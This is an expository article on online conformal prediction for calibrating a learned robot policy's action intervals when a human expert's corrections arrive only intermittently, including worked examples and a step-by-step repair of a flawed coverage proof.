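# Online conformal prediction for calibrating a robot's uncertainty from intermittent human feedback

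## The problem: a learned robot policy and a person who corrects it only sometimes

Online conformal prediction is a statistical method that puts a margin of error around a predictive model's outputs and adjusts the margin as the true answers come in. Applied to a robot, it draws an interval around each action that a learned controller proposes. The interval is meant to contain the action a human expert would have taken at a rate the user sets in advance, such as 90% of steps. The method works without knowledge of the controller's inner workings, but it needs the expert's actions, and a person working alongside a robot provides those only occasionally.

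*Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (Zhao, Simmons and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment that illustrates the whole problem. A robot arm holds a sponge and wipes a marker line off a whiteboard. A human expert, steering the arm with a virtual-reality controller, first gave 50 demonstrations, all straight strokes along the line. The researchers used these to train a policy, a function that takes images from two cameras and outputs the next 16 positions and orientations of the arm's hand. They then put the arm to work and had the expert switch from straight strokes to zigzags. None of the policy's inputs showed this change, so the only evidence of it came when the expert took over the arm. To imitate occasional human help, the researchers' interface prompted the expert to take over with a probability of 20%.

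The base policy is the learned function that maps observations to actions. The calibration method treats this function as a black box. A label is the action the expert would take at a given step. Every step has a label, but the robot receives it only if the expert gives feedback at that step.

### Imitation learning and its appetite for labels

Training a policy on examples of what an expert did is called imitation learning. Its simplest form, behavioural cloning, is ordinary supervised learning, in which a network learns to predict the expert's action from the observation. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, explain why this goes wrong on a robot. Supervised learning assumes that the inputs a model receives in use resemble those it was trained on, but a policy's own actions determine what it observes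 next. One mistake can lead to an observation that no demonstration contains, where further mistakes are likely. If a policy errs with probability ε on the states the expert visits, it can make as many as T²ε mistakes over a task of T steps. With an error rate of one in a thousand and a task of 100 steps, that is up to ten mistakes, compared with an average of 0.1 if mistakes did not lead to more mistakes.

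Their remedy, dataset aggregation (DAgger), trains a first policy on demonstrations, runs it, and records what the expert would have done in each state the policy reached. It then adds those pairs to the dataset, trains again on everything, and repeats. In early rounds the expert may take some of the actions, since an early policy can reach states that a better one would never see. After enough rounds, at least one of the resulting policies makes mistakes that grow in proportion to T instead of T², provided the expert could recover from a mistake within a few steps.

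In this form, DAgger needs a label at every state visited. These labels are easy to provide when the expert is a planning program, as in one of the original experiments, where the learner played *Super Mario Bros.*, but harder when the expert is a person. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) points out that people steer by feeling the machine respond, and that they give worse labels when they must supply actions without being in control. In HG-DAgger, the policy drives until the expert sees it enter an unsafe region. The expert then takes the wheel, brings the car back to safety and returns control to the policy. The algorithm records labels only during these recoveries.

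Feedback that the person gives without being asked, as here, is called human-gated. It is still common. In *Easy-IIL* (2026), a person watches the robot and steps in only when the task is close to failing, and in *RoboCopilot* (2025), the operator decides when to take control and when to give it back. Somebody therefore has to watch all the time. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021) argue in *ThriftyDAgger* that this cannot work when a few people supervise many robots, and favour robot-gated feedback, which the robot requests. They measure the supervisor's burden as the number of switches to human control, multiplied by the sum of the time lost in each switch and the number of actions the person then supplies. Five requests that each take 10 steps of switching and 16 steps of steering use 130 steps of the person's time, so a robot should ask rarely and at the right moments.

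DAgger also assumes that the expert stays the same. Zhao and colleagues use the term "expert shift" for a change, after training, in how the expert does the task. They distinguish it from covariate shift, in which the observations change, for example because of a new starting position. In the whiteboard task, the observations barely need to change, since the same sponge approaches the same line but the correct action is different. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) lists changes of task, environment and body among the reasons a learned skill may fail. It treats gathering experience as a separate difficulty, because real attempts take time, equipment and energy, and often a person's effort.

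### Why a policy can look certain and be wrong

A robot that decides when to ask for help needs to estimate its own uncertainty, and the usual measure is how much several proposed actions for the same input differ. These actions can come from an ensemble, which is a group of networks trained for the same task from different random starting points, often on different resamples of the demonstrations. Dropout gets a similar spread from one network by running the same input through it many times, with a random part of the network switched off each time.

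The variance of an ensemble's actions and the spread of dropout outputs both measure how familiar an input is. In *EnsembleDAgger*, Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018) call the ensemble's variance "doubt", and on a simulated pendulum they found that low doubt identified the states near the training data. In *DropoutDAgger* (2017), the same researchers had expected dropout outputs on a familiar input to cluster tightly around the expert's action. Familiarity does make the outputs cluster, but they cluster around the expert's action only if the expert still acts as the training data show.

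Suppose that three networks trained on straight strokes receive the same images of the whiteboard and predict sideways positions of −1, 0 and +1 millimetres from the line. Their standard deviation is about 0.8 mm. The expert, now zigzagging, would have the sponge 30 mm to one side. The ensemble's spread depends on the current images and the old demonstrations, not on the expert's new action, so for the same images it stays at about 0.8 mm. It would grow only if the new technique led the robot to unfamiliar views. Zhao and colleagues also suspect that the straight demonstrations in their task varied least while the sponge was touching the board, which is where the technique later changed.

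As a second safeguard, EnsembleDAgger hands control to the expert if the robot's proposed action is too far from the expert's. This test would detect a zigzag immediately, but it requires the expert's action. A robot without it can use a classifier trained to predict the disagreement, as the earlier method SafeDAgger did, but then the estimate again depends on past data.

Ensembles are still useful despite these problems, and engineers continue to rely on them. *SAFE-CHEM* (2026) uses ensemble variance to supervise a chemistry robot, on the hypothesis that variance rises with prediction error as the robot moves outside its training data. That hypothesis is reasonable for unfamiliar states, though there are exceptions even there. *Nothing to Disagree About* (2026) reports that in one family of world models, networks that predict how a robot's surroundings will change, the ensemble's members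 can drift towards the same well-supported region over a long prediction. They then agree more and more while all of them become less accurate. In *Disagreement-Regularized Imitation Learning for Image-Based Continuous Control with Gaussian and Beta Policies* (2026), a fixed ensemble often stayed below its alarm threshold when the learner's policy had a different mathematical form from the ensemble's. Hoque and colleagues add that the familiarity of a step doesn't indicate how much precision it requires. For example, bringing a fork to someone's mouth may be familiar to a robot and still require precision.

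### Calibrating on measured errors

The alternative is to measure how wrong the policy has been on cases where the answer is known. A nonconformity score is a number that says how far a label lies from the prediction; larger means worse. For a single coordinate of the sponge's position the natural choice is the absolute error, s(x, y) = |y − f(x)|, where x is the observation, f(x) the policy's proposal and y the label. The prediction set for a new observation then consists of all actions whose score is at most some threshold q:

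C(x) = { y : s(x, y) ≤ q }.

With the absolute error, the set is the interval from f(x) − q to f(x) + q. A miss occurs when the label falls outside it. The user chooses a target miss rate α, such as 0.1. Coverage, the probability that the set contains the label, should then be at least 1 − α.

Ensembles can still help set the width of the interval. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) treats ensemble and dropout variance as rules of thumb that can be built into the score by dividing the error by the variance or another measure of spread. The interval then widens where the networks disagree, and the threshold corrects for spread that overstates or understates the error. The score measures agreement with the expert, not danger. As Hoque and colleagues note, a large gap between the robot's action and the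 person's may be harmless while the gripper moves through free space, but serious when it is closing on an object.

The simplest way to choose q is split conformal prediction. It keeps the data for calibration separate from the data for training, because a network's errors on its own training examples are flattering. Take 19 labelled cases that the policy has never seen, compute the 19 scores and sort them. In millimetres they might be

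0.5, 0.8, 1.1, 1.3, 1.6, 1.9, 2.1, 2.4, 2.6, 2.9, 3.1, 3.4, 3.8, 4.1, 4.5, 5.0, 5.6, 6.3, 8.0.

With n calibration scores sorted from smallest to largest, the rule uses the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Here that position is 20 × 0.9 = 18, and the 18th score is 6.3 mm. If the policy next outputs a position of 40 mm along some axis, the interval runs from 33.7 to 46.3 mm.

This works because, if the new case and the 19 old ones all arose in the same way, the new case's unseen score is equally likely to have any rank among the 20, from smallest to largest. It is at most 6.3 mm exactly when no more than 17 of the old scores lie below it, which puts it among the 18 smallest. The chance of that is 18 in 20, or 90%, and ties can only raise it. The argument doesn't depend on the policy's quality or the shape of the error distribution, so a bad policy gets the same 90%, but with a much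 wider interval.

The n + 1 counts the new case among the ranks. With ten calibration scores, a naive 90% cut would take the ninth smallest, and a new score would be at or below it only 9 times in 11, or 82%. The correct rule takes the tenth. With eight scores, the rule calls for the ninth smallest, which does not exist, so the method has to return every possible action. At α = 0.1, a robot therefore needs at least nine labels before split conformal prediction can rule out any action.

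The argument requires exchangeability. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) defines a sequence of random variables as exchangeable if every reordering of it has the same joint distribution. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, and so are draws without replacement from a fixed pool. Because the order of the cases carries no information, the new case is no more likely than any other to be the worst.

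The resulting 90% averages over different kinds of cases, among other things. Angelopoulos and Bates imagine a population in which 90% of people belong to group A and 10% to group B. Prediction sets that always contain the true label for group A and never for group B have 90% coverage. Similarly, if contact made up a tenth of the steps in the whiteboard task, the intervals could be right on every step of the approach and wrong on every step of contact and still have 90% coverage. A guarantee for each individual observation would rule this out, but no method can give one in general without further assumptions about the data.

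The 90% is also an average over calibration sets. Any one set of 19 cases fixes a threshold whose coverage may be above or below the target. If the scores are continuous and the cases independent, that coverage follows a Beta(18, 2) distribution for n = 19 and α = 0.1. The distribution has a mean of 0.9 and a standard deviation of about 0.07, so roughly one calibration set in twelve gives true coverage below 80%. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest about 1,000 calibration cases, which usually bring coverage to between 88% and 92%, but people correcting robots by hand do not produce that many labels in an afternoon.

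### How a deployed robot breaks the guarantee

The steps of a robot's run are not exchangeable, because each step depends on the ones before it. If the sponge slowly drifts off course, for example, the error rises a little at every step. When 19 consecutive scores are used for calibration, the 20th is larger than all of them. It therefore exceeds the 18th smallest, which is the cutoff, so the interval is certain to miss even though its nominal chance of missing was 10%. Ross and colleagues' point about imitation learning also applies to calibration, since a policy that influences its own inputs violates the assumptions behind both its training and its calibration.

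The expert or the surroundings may also change. If the threshold stays at 6.3 mm and the policy still proposes the centre of the line, but the expert zigzags evenly between 30 mm on one side and 30 mm on the other, the expert's position is within 6.3 mm of the centre on 21% of steps. Coverage has then dropped from 90%, although the interval is as wide as before.

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, show the same kind of failure on real records of electricity use in Australia, where ordinary conformal intervals fell far below their 90% target for a substantial stretch of time. They also work out how much coverage a departure from exchangeability can cost. Let Z be the whole sequence of calibration cases and the new case, and let Zⁱ be the same sequence after the new case has changed places with the i-th. The total variation distance d(Z,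 Zⁱ) is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two sequences give to any event: 0 if the swap is undetectable, 1 if it is obvious. For the ordinary, unweighted method,

loss of coverage ≤ [ d(Z, Z¹) + … + d(Z, Zⁿ) ] / (n + 1).

With 19 cases and a drift so mild that each distance is 0.05, the loss is at most 4.75 percentage points, so the method can tolerate slight dependence. After an abrupt switch to zigzags, every calibration case dates from before the change and the distances may be close to 1, in which case the bound guarantees almost nothing. Barber and colleagues propose giving recent cases more weight. This helps with gradual drift, but the user must fix the weights beforehand and have recent labelled cases.

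Episodes often pass without any correction from the person. In *I3L* (2026), three operators corrected a robot that was learning to hang mugs, over three rounds of 25 episodes each. Their cumulative share of intervention fell from 16.1% to 11.8%, from 34.6% to 19.9% and from 16.4% to 14.7%, respectively. By the end, between 40% and 55% of each operator's episodes had passed without a takeover. If takeovers are the only source of labels, those episodes produced none. Interactive imitation learning aims for this decline, since a better policy needs less correction, but it is a problem for calibration. Labels become scarce just when people start to trust the robot, and a later change in the expert's habits may then go unrecorded for a long time.

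The labelled steps are also an unrepresentative sample of all the steps. They tend to arrive in runs, because a person who has taken over keeps control for a while (16 steps at a time on the whiteboard), and neighbouring steps carry much the same information. Under human gating, labels come from steps where something looked wrong, and under robot gating, from steps where the robot's own estimate was high. A threshold computed from labelled steps alone may therefore be far off for the rest. The unlabelled steps still count, because an interval misses whenever the expert's action would have fallen outside it, whether or not the expert gave a label.

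A method for such a robot must process the steps in the order they come, without assuming that the expert will keep behaving as before. The natural standard for it is long-run coverage, which is the share of all steps, labelled and unlabelled, on which the prediction set contains the expert's action. The question is what can be guaranteed about that share from only a few labels.

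## Adjusting the interval when every label arrives

Suppose for now that the expert labels every step, so the robot learns after each action whether its interval contained the expert's action. It can then widen the interval after a miss and narrow it slightly after a hit. Two standard rules do this. One changes the error level used to read a threshold off the past scores, and the other changes the threshold directly.

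### Moving the error level

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, started this line of work. Their method, adaptive conformal inference, keeps the sorted list of scores from split conformal prediction but varies the position of the cut. A nominal error level α_t starts at the target α. The threshold at step t is the smallest past score that has at least a share 1 − α_t of the past scores at or below it. After each label, the level changes by the rule

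α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t),

where γ is the step size. A miss lowers the level, which moves the cut towards the larger scores.

With the 19 scores from the whiteboard example as a fixed list, α = 0.1 and γ = 0.1, the first threshold is 6.3 mm. A miss lowers the level from 0.1 to 0.01, and the threshold becomes the largest score, 8.0 mm. A second miss lowers the level to −0.08. The threshold would then have to be above 108% of the past scores, which is impossible, so the method returns an infinite interval. Each hit then raises the level by only 0.01, so the interval stays infinite for eight steps. Gibbs and Candès used γ = 0.005 in their experiments, and with that value it takes 23 misses in a row to produce an infinite interval.

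The guarantee depends on these infinite intervals. When the level falls below zero, the interval contains every action, so a miss is impossible and the level must rise. When the level exceeds one, the interval is empty, so a miss is certain and the level must fall. The level therefore stays between −γ and 1 + γ.

Gibbs and Candès tested the method on forecasts of the daily volatility of 12 stocks. They show four in detail, which they chose because a fixed error level clearly failed on them. One is the mortgage company Fannie Mae, for which the fixed level failed during the 2008 financial crisis. Over moving windows of 500 trading days, the adaptive method's coverage varied no more than it would if misses occurred independently at a rate of 10%.

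### Moving the threshold

An infinite interval gives a robot no indication of how far off its policy might be. Zhao and colleagues cite this weakness and build on quantile tracking instead, a rule that Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani (2023), in *Conformal PID Control for Time Series Prediction*, apply to the threshold itself:

q_{t+1} = q_t + γ(err_t − α).

The step size now has the units of the score. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.1 mm, a miss raises the threshold by 0.09 mm and a hit lowers it by 0.01 mm, so the threshold holds steady when one step in ten is a miss, which is the target. Two misses in a row raise the threshold from 6.3 to 6.48 mm, whereas under adaptive conformal inference it went to infinity.

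Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani show that adaptive conformal inference is quantile tracking applied to a different score, roughly the share of past scores that lie below the new one. That share is always between 0 and 1, so the guarantee for adaptive conformal inference holds even if the original scores have no upper limit. Quantile tracking requires the scores to stay below some finite bound B, as they do for a robot arm with limited reach, but the user doesn't need to know the value of B.

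The update is also a form of gradient descent, the standard procedure of changing a number in whichever direction reduces a loss. The loss here is the quantile loss, or pinball loss:

ρ(s, q) = (1 − α)(s − q) if s > q,
ρ(s, q) = α(q − s) if s ≤ q.

At α = 0.1, a threshold 3 mm too low gives a loss of 2.7, and one 3 mm too high gives a loss of 0.3. Over many scores, the total loss is smallest at the 1 − α quantile. Raising q by a small amount δ reduces the loss by (1 − α)δ for every score above q and increases it by αδ for every score below, and these changes balance when a share α of the scores lies above q. As a function of q, the loss for a single score has slope −(1 − α) after a miss and α after a hit. Subtracting γ times this slope from q raises q by γ(1 − α) after a miss and lowers it by γα after a hit, which is the update.

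The slope depends only on whether the label falls inside or outside the interval, so a label 1 mm outside raises the threshold as much as a label 25 mm outside. If the expert starts holding the sponge 30 mm to one side, a threshold that starts at 6.3 mm and rises by 0.09 mm per miss takes 264 misses in a row to reach 30 mm.

### Why the average miss rate approaches the target

The guarantee for quantile tracking has a short proof. Let every score lie between 0 and B, and let the first threshold q_1 lie in the same range. Adding up all the updates from step 1 to step T, the intermediate thresholds cancel and leave

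q_{T+1} − q_1 = γ × [(err_1 − α) + … + (err_T − α)].

Dividing by γT turns the right-hand side into the average miss rate minus α:

average miss rate − α = (q_{T+1} − q_1) / (γT).

It remains to show that the threshold cannot wander far. When q_t is at or above B, no score can exceed it, so the step is a hit and the threshold falls. It can therefore get above B only through a single miss from below, which adds γ(1 − α). When q_t is below zero, the prediction set is empty, so the step is a miss and the threshold rises. It can get below zero only through a single hit, which subtracts γα. The threshold thus always stays between −γα and B + γ(1 − α), and its distance from q_1 is at most B + γ. Hence

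| average miss rate − α | ≤ (B + γ) / (γT).

This argument doesn't use probability, so the bound holds for every sequence of scores, including one that an opponent picks after seeing each interval. It therefore holds even when the robot's steps depend on one another or the expert's habits change.

A larger step size gives a tighter guarantee. Suppose B is 50 mm and the run lasts 1,000 steps. With γ = 0.1 mm, the average miss rate is only guaranteed to be within 50 percentage points of the target, which is almost useless. With γ = 3 mm, it is guaranteed to be within 1.8 points. The corresponding bound for adaptive conformal inference, started at α_1 = 0.1 with γ = 0.005, is 18 points after 1,000 steps. Gibbs and Candès argue that nobody can improve much on this bound without assuming something about how good the starting level is.

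The bound keeps getting tighter as γ grows, even when the interval becomes too wide to be useful. At γ = 1,000 mm, the bound is about 0.1 percentage points, but a single miss raises the threshold by 900 mm, and the interval then contains every possible action for the next eight or nine steps.

### Choosing the step size

A small constant step leaves the interval too narrow for a long time after a change, while a large one makes the interval's width fluctuate. Gibbs and Candès derive an error bound that favours a step proportional to the square root of how fast the right error level is changing. The bound supports using a larger step when that level changes faster, but the user doesn't know the rate and so can't calculate the step from it.

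Constant steps have a further drawback, even when the scores are independent draws from one distribution. *Online conformal prediction with decaying step sizes* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) proves that, in an endless stream of such scores, the chance that the next set contains the label keeps returning to both 0 and 1. With B = 50 mm and γ = 3 mm, for example, 19 misses in a row are enough to push the threshold past every possible score, and a run that long is certain to come eventually.

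Their remedy is a step that shrinks over time, for example in proportion to t^(−0.6). For steps that never increase, the bound becomes (B + γ_1)/(γ_T T), which still goes to zero, but more slowly. On independent data, the threshold converges to the true 1 − α quantile if that quantile is unique. The steps must shrink fast enough that their squares have a finite sum, but slowly enough that the steps themselves have an infinite sum, so that the threshold can still move any distance.

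A constant step of 0.05 and the shrinking step gave indistinguishable long-run coverage on Australian electricity demand and on a shuffled stream of 45,000 ImageNet photographs. The chance of covering the next label, estimated on held-out data, kept oscillating with the constant step and was much steadier with the shrinking one. Coverage over moving windows of 1,000 steps was closer to 90% with the constant step, but the researchers attribute this to overcorrection. After a few chance misses, the constant-step rule makes the interval so wide that it is certain to cover the next label, which corrects the average but makes the individual intervals worse.

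For a robot whose expert may change technique, a shrinking step is risky. If γ starts at 3 mm and falls as t^(−0.6), it is about 0.012 mm at step 10,000, and a threshold of 6.3 mm would need more than 2,000 misses to reach 30 mm. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates therefore also prove a bound for any sequence of positive steps, so a user can enlarge the step again on noticing a change. The bound is

(B + largest step)/T × [1/γ_1 + |1/γ_2 − 1/γ_1| + … + |1/γ_T − 1/γ_{T−1}|].

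It still shrinks to zero if resets are rare compared with the length of the run and the step does not become too small between resets.

A common choice is to scale the step to the size of recent errors. Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani usually set it to a tenth of the largest score in a recent window. If that score is 8 mm, a miss adds 0.72 mm. Once a 30 mm error enters the window, a miss adds 2.7 mm, and the threshold needs nine misses to get from 6.3 to 30 mm instead of 264. The threshold now responds faster after a large error, whereas the basic update ignores the error's size. Zhao and colleagues also found that scaling the step this way gave better coverage than a constant step. *Error-quantified Conformal Inference for Time Series* (2025) and *Efficient conformal prediction intervals for time series* (2026) both use the difference between the largest and smallest recent scores as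 the scale. The 2026 paper also combines several differently tuned controllers, so that less depends on one setting.

Scaling the step weakens the theoretical guarantee. If the step jumped between 0.8 and 3 mm at every update, each jump would add 0.92 to the bracket in the general bound, and the bound would never fall below 1. A long window helps because its maximum changes less often.

Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani compared the two update rules by forecasting Amazon's daily opening price from 2006 to 2014. At the default step sizes, the coverage of both rules oscillated noticeably around the 90% target. They then raised the step size to 0.1 for adaptive conformal inference and to half the largest recent score for quantile tracking. Both rules now held coverage very close to the target, but adaptive conformal inference did so by frequently returning infinite intervals, while quantile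 tracking made much milder corrections.

In *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms*, Liu, Dobriban and Orabona (2026) adjust the interval without a step size. They point out that a user facing an arbitrary stream can't tune a step size on past data, because the future may not resemble it. They instead treat the problem as investing in two imaginary stocks, one of which pays off after a miss and the other after a hit. An established portfolio strategy divides the money between them, and the bets determine the interval's width. The coverage guarantee holds even if the scores grow over time as a power of t, and in their experiments the method gave a better trade-off between width and coverage than earlier online methods.

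### What long-run coverage leaves open

Long-run coverage is easy to achieve without learning anything from the data. In *Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* (2023), Bhatnagar, Wang and colleagues describe a rule that outputs the largest possible set on 90% of steps and the smallest on the other 10%. Its coverage is 90%, but the size of the set doesn't indicate how uncertain the robot is.

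The quantile loss penalizes such a rule. If every score is 5 mm and B is 50 mm, the loss per step is 0.1 × 45 = 4.5 for a threshold of 50 mm and 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 for a threshold of zero, whereas a constant threshold of 5 mm has no loss. The rule's total loss in excess of the best fixed threshold's, called regret, therefore grows in proportion to the number of steps. For a sensible rule, regret per step should become negligible.

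Low regret alone doesn't guarantee the target coverage either. Liu and colleagues discuss a stream in which every score equals the same number S and the threshold at step t is S + 1/√t. The total excess loss after T steps is at most 2α√T, so the average per step shrinks toward zero, yet coverage stays at 100%. They show that a stricter measure, linearized regret, does imply coverage when it is low. It replaces the difference in loss between the chosen threshold and a fixed alternative with the slope of the loss at the chosen threshold times the difference between the two thresholds. If misses and hits aren't in the target proportion, the slopes add up to a large total, and the linearized regret is large against some alternative.

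Split conformal prediction can reach 90% coverage while missing at every contact with the whiteboard, and learning from every label doesn't prevent this. Suppose the robot repeats a cycle of nine approach steps, each with an error of 1 mm, and one contact step with an error of 30 mm. Quantile tracking starts at 6.3 mm with γ = 0.1 mm. The nine approach steps are hits and lower the threshold by 0.09 mm in total. The contact step is a miss and raises it by 0.09 mm. The threshold is then back at 6.3 mm, and the cycle repeats indefinitely because the updates cancel when coverage is 90%.

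Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani suggest counting coverage errors separately for different groups of inputs, or only over a recent window. A robot could keep one threshold for contact and another for free movement, although each would then be updated with fewer labels. They also propose adding a second model that forecasts the next score, while the online update corrects the remaining error. The second model helps when the errors have a pattern, such as a peak at every contact, but otherwise only adds noise. In forecasts of COVID-19 deaths in California during the winter of 2020–21, the official ensemble's 80% intervals contained the true count in two of ten weeks, and the corrected intervals contained it in seven.

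### The price of enforcing coverage

A strict guarantee on long-run coverage can make the intervals worse when the data are well behaved. *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (Gui, Barber and Ma, 2026) compares online methods with an ideal rule that knows the distribution of the scores and gives every new label exactly a 90% chance of falling inside the set. After 10,000 independent steps, even this rule's number of misses typically differs from the expected 1,000 by about 30, purely by chance. Quantile tracking with B = 50 mm and γ = 3 mm always stays within 17.7 misses of 1,000. To stay within that limit, it has to produce hits and misses that the ideal rule would not.

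Gui and colleagues compare a method with the ideal rule by counting disagreements, the steps on which the label lies in exactly one of their two sets. They require the average miss rate to stay within a constant times T^(−β) of the target on every sequence, where a larger β means a stricter guarantee and β = 1 corresponds to a constant step size. For independent data, they prove that the smallest achievable number of disagreements grows as T^max(1/2, β). Up to β = 1/2, the guarantee does not increase this growth rate, because any method that has to learn the distribution already disagrees with the ideal rule on the order of √T times. Above 1/2, the guarantee determines the growth rate, even for a method that knows the distribution.

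Quantile tracking with shrinking steps produces more disagreements than necessary, with the number growing as T^((1+β)/2) for every β between 0 and 1. At β = 0.3, a run 100 times longer has about 20 times as many disagreements, compared with 10 times for the best method. The best method is ordinary split conformal prediction with an override that outputs every action when one more miss would break the guarantee, and no actions when one more hit would. Simulations with 500 runs of 250,000 steps agreed with these rates, and at β = 0.3 the override made the results almost no worse. However, a robot's steps are not independent, and Gui and colleagues leave open how to keep the sets informative when the distribution drifts.

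When the labels drift, the width of the interval becomes the main difficulty. *Online Conformal Prediction with Efficiency Guarantees* (Srinivas, 2025) compares a method's average interval width with the width of the best fixed interval chosen in hindsight, and uses an example with a target coverage of 50%. Translated into lengths, the labels vary over 10 mm in the first half of a run, then over either a metre or 0.1 mm in the second half. If they vary over a metre, the best fixed interval covers the first half and is at most 10 mm wide. If they vary over 0.1 mm, it covers the second half and is at most 0.1 mm wide. A method can't tell during the first half which case it is in. If it covers those labels, its intervals may turn out around 100 times too wide, and if it skips them, it may need metre-wide intervals later to reach 50% coverage.

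Srinivas proves that any method whose coverage tends to the target on arbitrary sequences must use very wide intervals in the worst case. A method can keep the width within a constant factor of the best only if it misses several times more often than the target allows. No single method is optimal for both arbitrary and exchangeable sequences. These results are compatible with the guarantee that Gui and colleagues obtain without a trade-off, because their measure counts disagreements about coverage and does not include width.

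Many rules achieve the same coverage, so one can choose among them by their consequences. *Online Conformal Prediction Methods for Sequential Loss Minimization* (Wang, Zhou and Dobriban, 2026) does this for problems with a few possible outcomes, a few possible actions and a known loss for each combination. At every step, the method builds several candidate sets, works out a cautious action for each and picks the set whose action has the lowest estimated loss. The quantile-tracking rule adjusts an offset shared by all the candidates, widening them after a miss and narrowing them after a hit, so the telescoping proof of coverage holds whichever candidate the method picks.

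They tested it on electricity price spikes, consumer complaints, air quality in Beijing and flooding on the Mississippi, using a loss that weighted insufficient protection nine times as heavily as excess protection. Coverage was similar to that of adaptive conformal inference (89.9% to 90.0%, compared with 90.1% to 91.2%), but the average loss was between 5% (complaints) and 73% (floods) lower.

Much of the gain seems to come from how the method turns a set into an action. When Wang and colleagues fixed the error level instead of choosing it at each step, the loss changed by at most 3% on three of the four datasets. Their action rule also improved the results of ordinary adaptive conformal inference in every setting they tried. The advantage over acting on the predicted probabilities was smaller on the air-quality and flood data, at 4% and 8%, and it disappeared on the air-quality data when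 the loss for insufficient protection was only three times as large. A robot that proposes continuous movements would first need a comparable table of losses, with one value for being 5 mm off in free space and another for being 5 mm off at contact.

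## Adjusting the interval when labels are intermittent

A robot that receives the expert's action on only one step in five can still use quantile tracking, but it needs a rule for the other four steps. The method of Zhao and colleagues, intermittent quantile tracking, leaves the threshold where it is when no label arrives and moves it further than usual when one does. Let obs_t be 1 if the robot receives the label at step t and 0 if it doesn't, and let p_t be the observation probability, the chance that obs_t is 1. The rule is

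q_{t+1} = q_t + (γ_t / p_t)(err_t − α) obs_t.

When a step is unlabelled, the robot can't tell whether its interval was a hit or a miss, so the update multiplies the unknown err_t by obs_t = 0, which removes it. If every label arrives, p_t is 1 and the rule is ordinary quantile tracking.

### Weighting the labels that arrive

On the whiteboard, p was 0.2 for unprompted feedback. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.1 mm, a labelled miss raises the threshold by 0.45 mm and a labelled hit lowers it by 0.05 mm, five times as much as under full labels. Since only one miss in five is labelled, a miss raises the threshold by 0.2 × 0.45 = 0.09 mm on average, the same as under full labels.

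Dividing by the probability of observation is called inverse-probability weighting. *Online Conformal Probabilistic Numerics via Adaptive Edge-Cloud Offloading* (Hou, Park and colleagues, 2025) identifies it with the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, a standard tool for missing data. For example, a survey that reaches half of the households in a city and a tenth of those in the surrounding countryside can estimate a regional total by counting each city reply twice and each country reply ten times. The estimate is right on average whatever the households answer, as long as the probabilities are correct and a household's answer doesn't affect its chance of being reached. For the robot, the second condition means that a label must not be more likely because the interval missed. People who step in to correct visible mistakes will often break this condition.

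The label-efficient forecaster of Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, an earlier method for learning from few labels, uses the same weighting. It queries the outcome at random steps and uses each outcome to update its estimates for all the options. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (Skalse, Pona and colleagues, 2026) adapts that forecaster to choose a conformal threshold.

Zhao and colleagues also give an intermittent version of adaptive conformal inference, which moves the error level by the weighted amount:

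α_{t+1} = α_t + (γ / p_t)(α − err_t) obs_t.

When labels are rare, this version reaches infinite intervals after fewer labelled misses. At γ = 0.005 and p = 0.1, each labelled miss lowers the level by 0.045, so three in a row take it from 0.1 to below zero, compared with 23 under full labels. It then takes seven labelled hits, or about 70 steps, to bring the level back to zero.

The list of past scores also has gaps. To compensate, the method gives each observed score a weight of 1/p_i. It then estimates the share of scores below a threshold by adding up the weights of the observed scores below it and dividing by the number of steps in a recent window. This estimate is right on average but can be wrong in a particular window. In a window of 100 steps with p = 0.1, eight labels have a total weight of 80, so the estimated share can't exceed 80%. No finite threshold reaches the required 90%,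 and the interval is infinite again. A window has eight or fewer labels about a third of the time. Dividing by the total weight instead of the number of steps would avoid this problem.

### A guarantee for the average over runs

Zhao and colleagues state a guarantee of the same form as the one for full labels. For a constant γ, with p the smallest observation probability, it is

| average miss rate − α | ≤ (B + γ/p) / (γT)

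for every run length T. As printed, this is a bound on the realized miss rate, meaning the share of misses in the run that actually takes place. It can't hold for every run.

For example, take B = 50 mm, γ = 3 mm and p = 0.1. The right-hand side is then 26.7/T, or 67 percentage points after 40 steps. Suppose the expert always holds the sponge 30 mm from the robot's proposal and the threshold starts at 6.3 mm. In about one run in 68, no label arrives during the first 40 steps. The threshold then never moves and every step is a miss, so the miss rate is 100%, 90 points above the target. Longer runs don't remove the problem, because the chance of a run without labels falls but never reaches zero, while the bound keeps shrinking.

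The proof wrongly holds the whole sequence of hits and misses fixed while averaging over which labels arrive. The stated reason is that a label's arrival is independent of everything else once the current observation is known. But each label that arrives moves the threshold, which affects later misses.

A two-step example shows the difference. Suppose the policy's error is 6.5 mm at both steps, the threshold starts at 6.3 mm, and a labelled miss raises it by 0.45 mm. The first step is a miss. If its label arrives, the threshold rises to 6.75 mm and the second step is a hit. If it doesn't, the second step is another miss. The second step's outcome therefore reveals whether the first label arrived. Given which steps were misses, the probability that the label arrived is either 0 or 1, not the 20% that the proof uses.

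Taking the average one step at a time repairs the argument. Consider step t just before it is decided whether the label arrives. The threshold, the robot's observation and the expert's action are already fixed, so err_t is fixed too. With probability p_t the threshold moves by (γ/p_t)(err_t − α), and otherwise it stays put. Its average move is therefore

p_t × (γ/p_t)(err_t − α) = γ(err_t − α),

which is the move under full labels. Now average over everything that could have happened before step t. Writing E for this average and P(err_t = 1) for the probability of a miss at step t,

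E[q_{t+1}] − E[q_t] = γ [P(err_t = 1) − α].

Adding up the steps from 1 to T cancels the intermediate thresholds, as in the proof for full labels. Dividing by γT gives

expected miss rate − α = (E[q_{T+1}] − q_1) / (γT),

where the expected miss rate is the average of the T miss probabilities.

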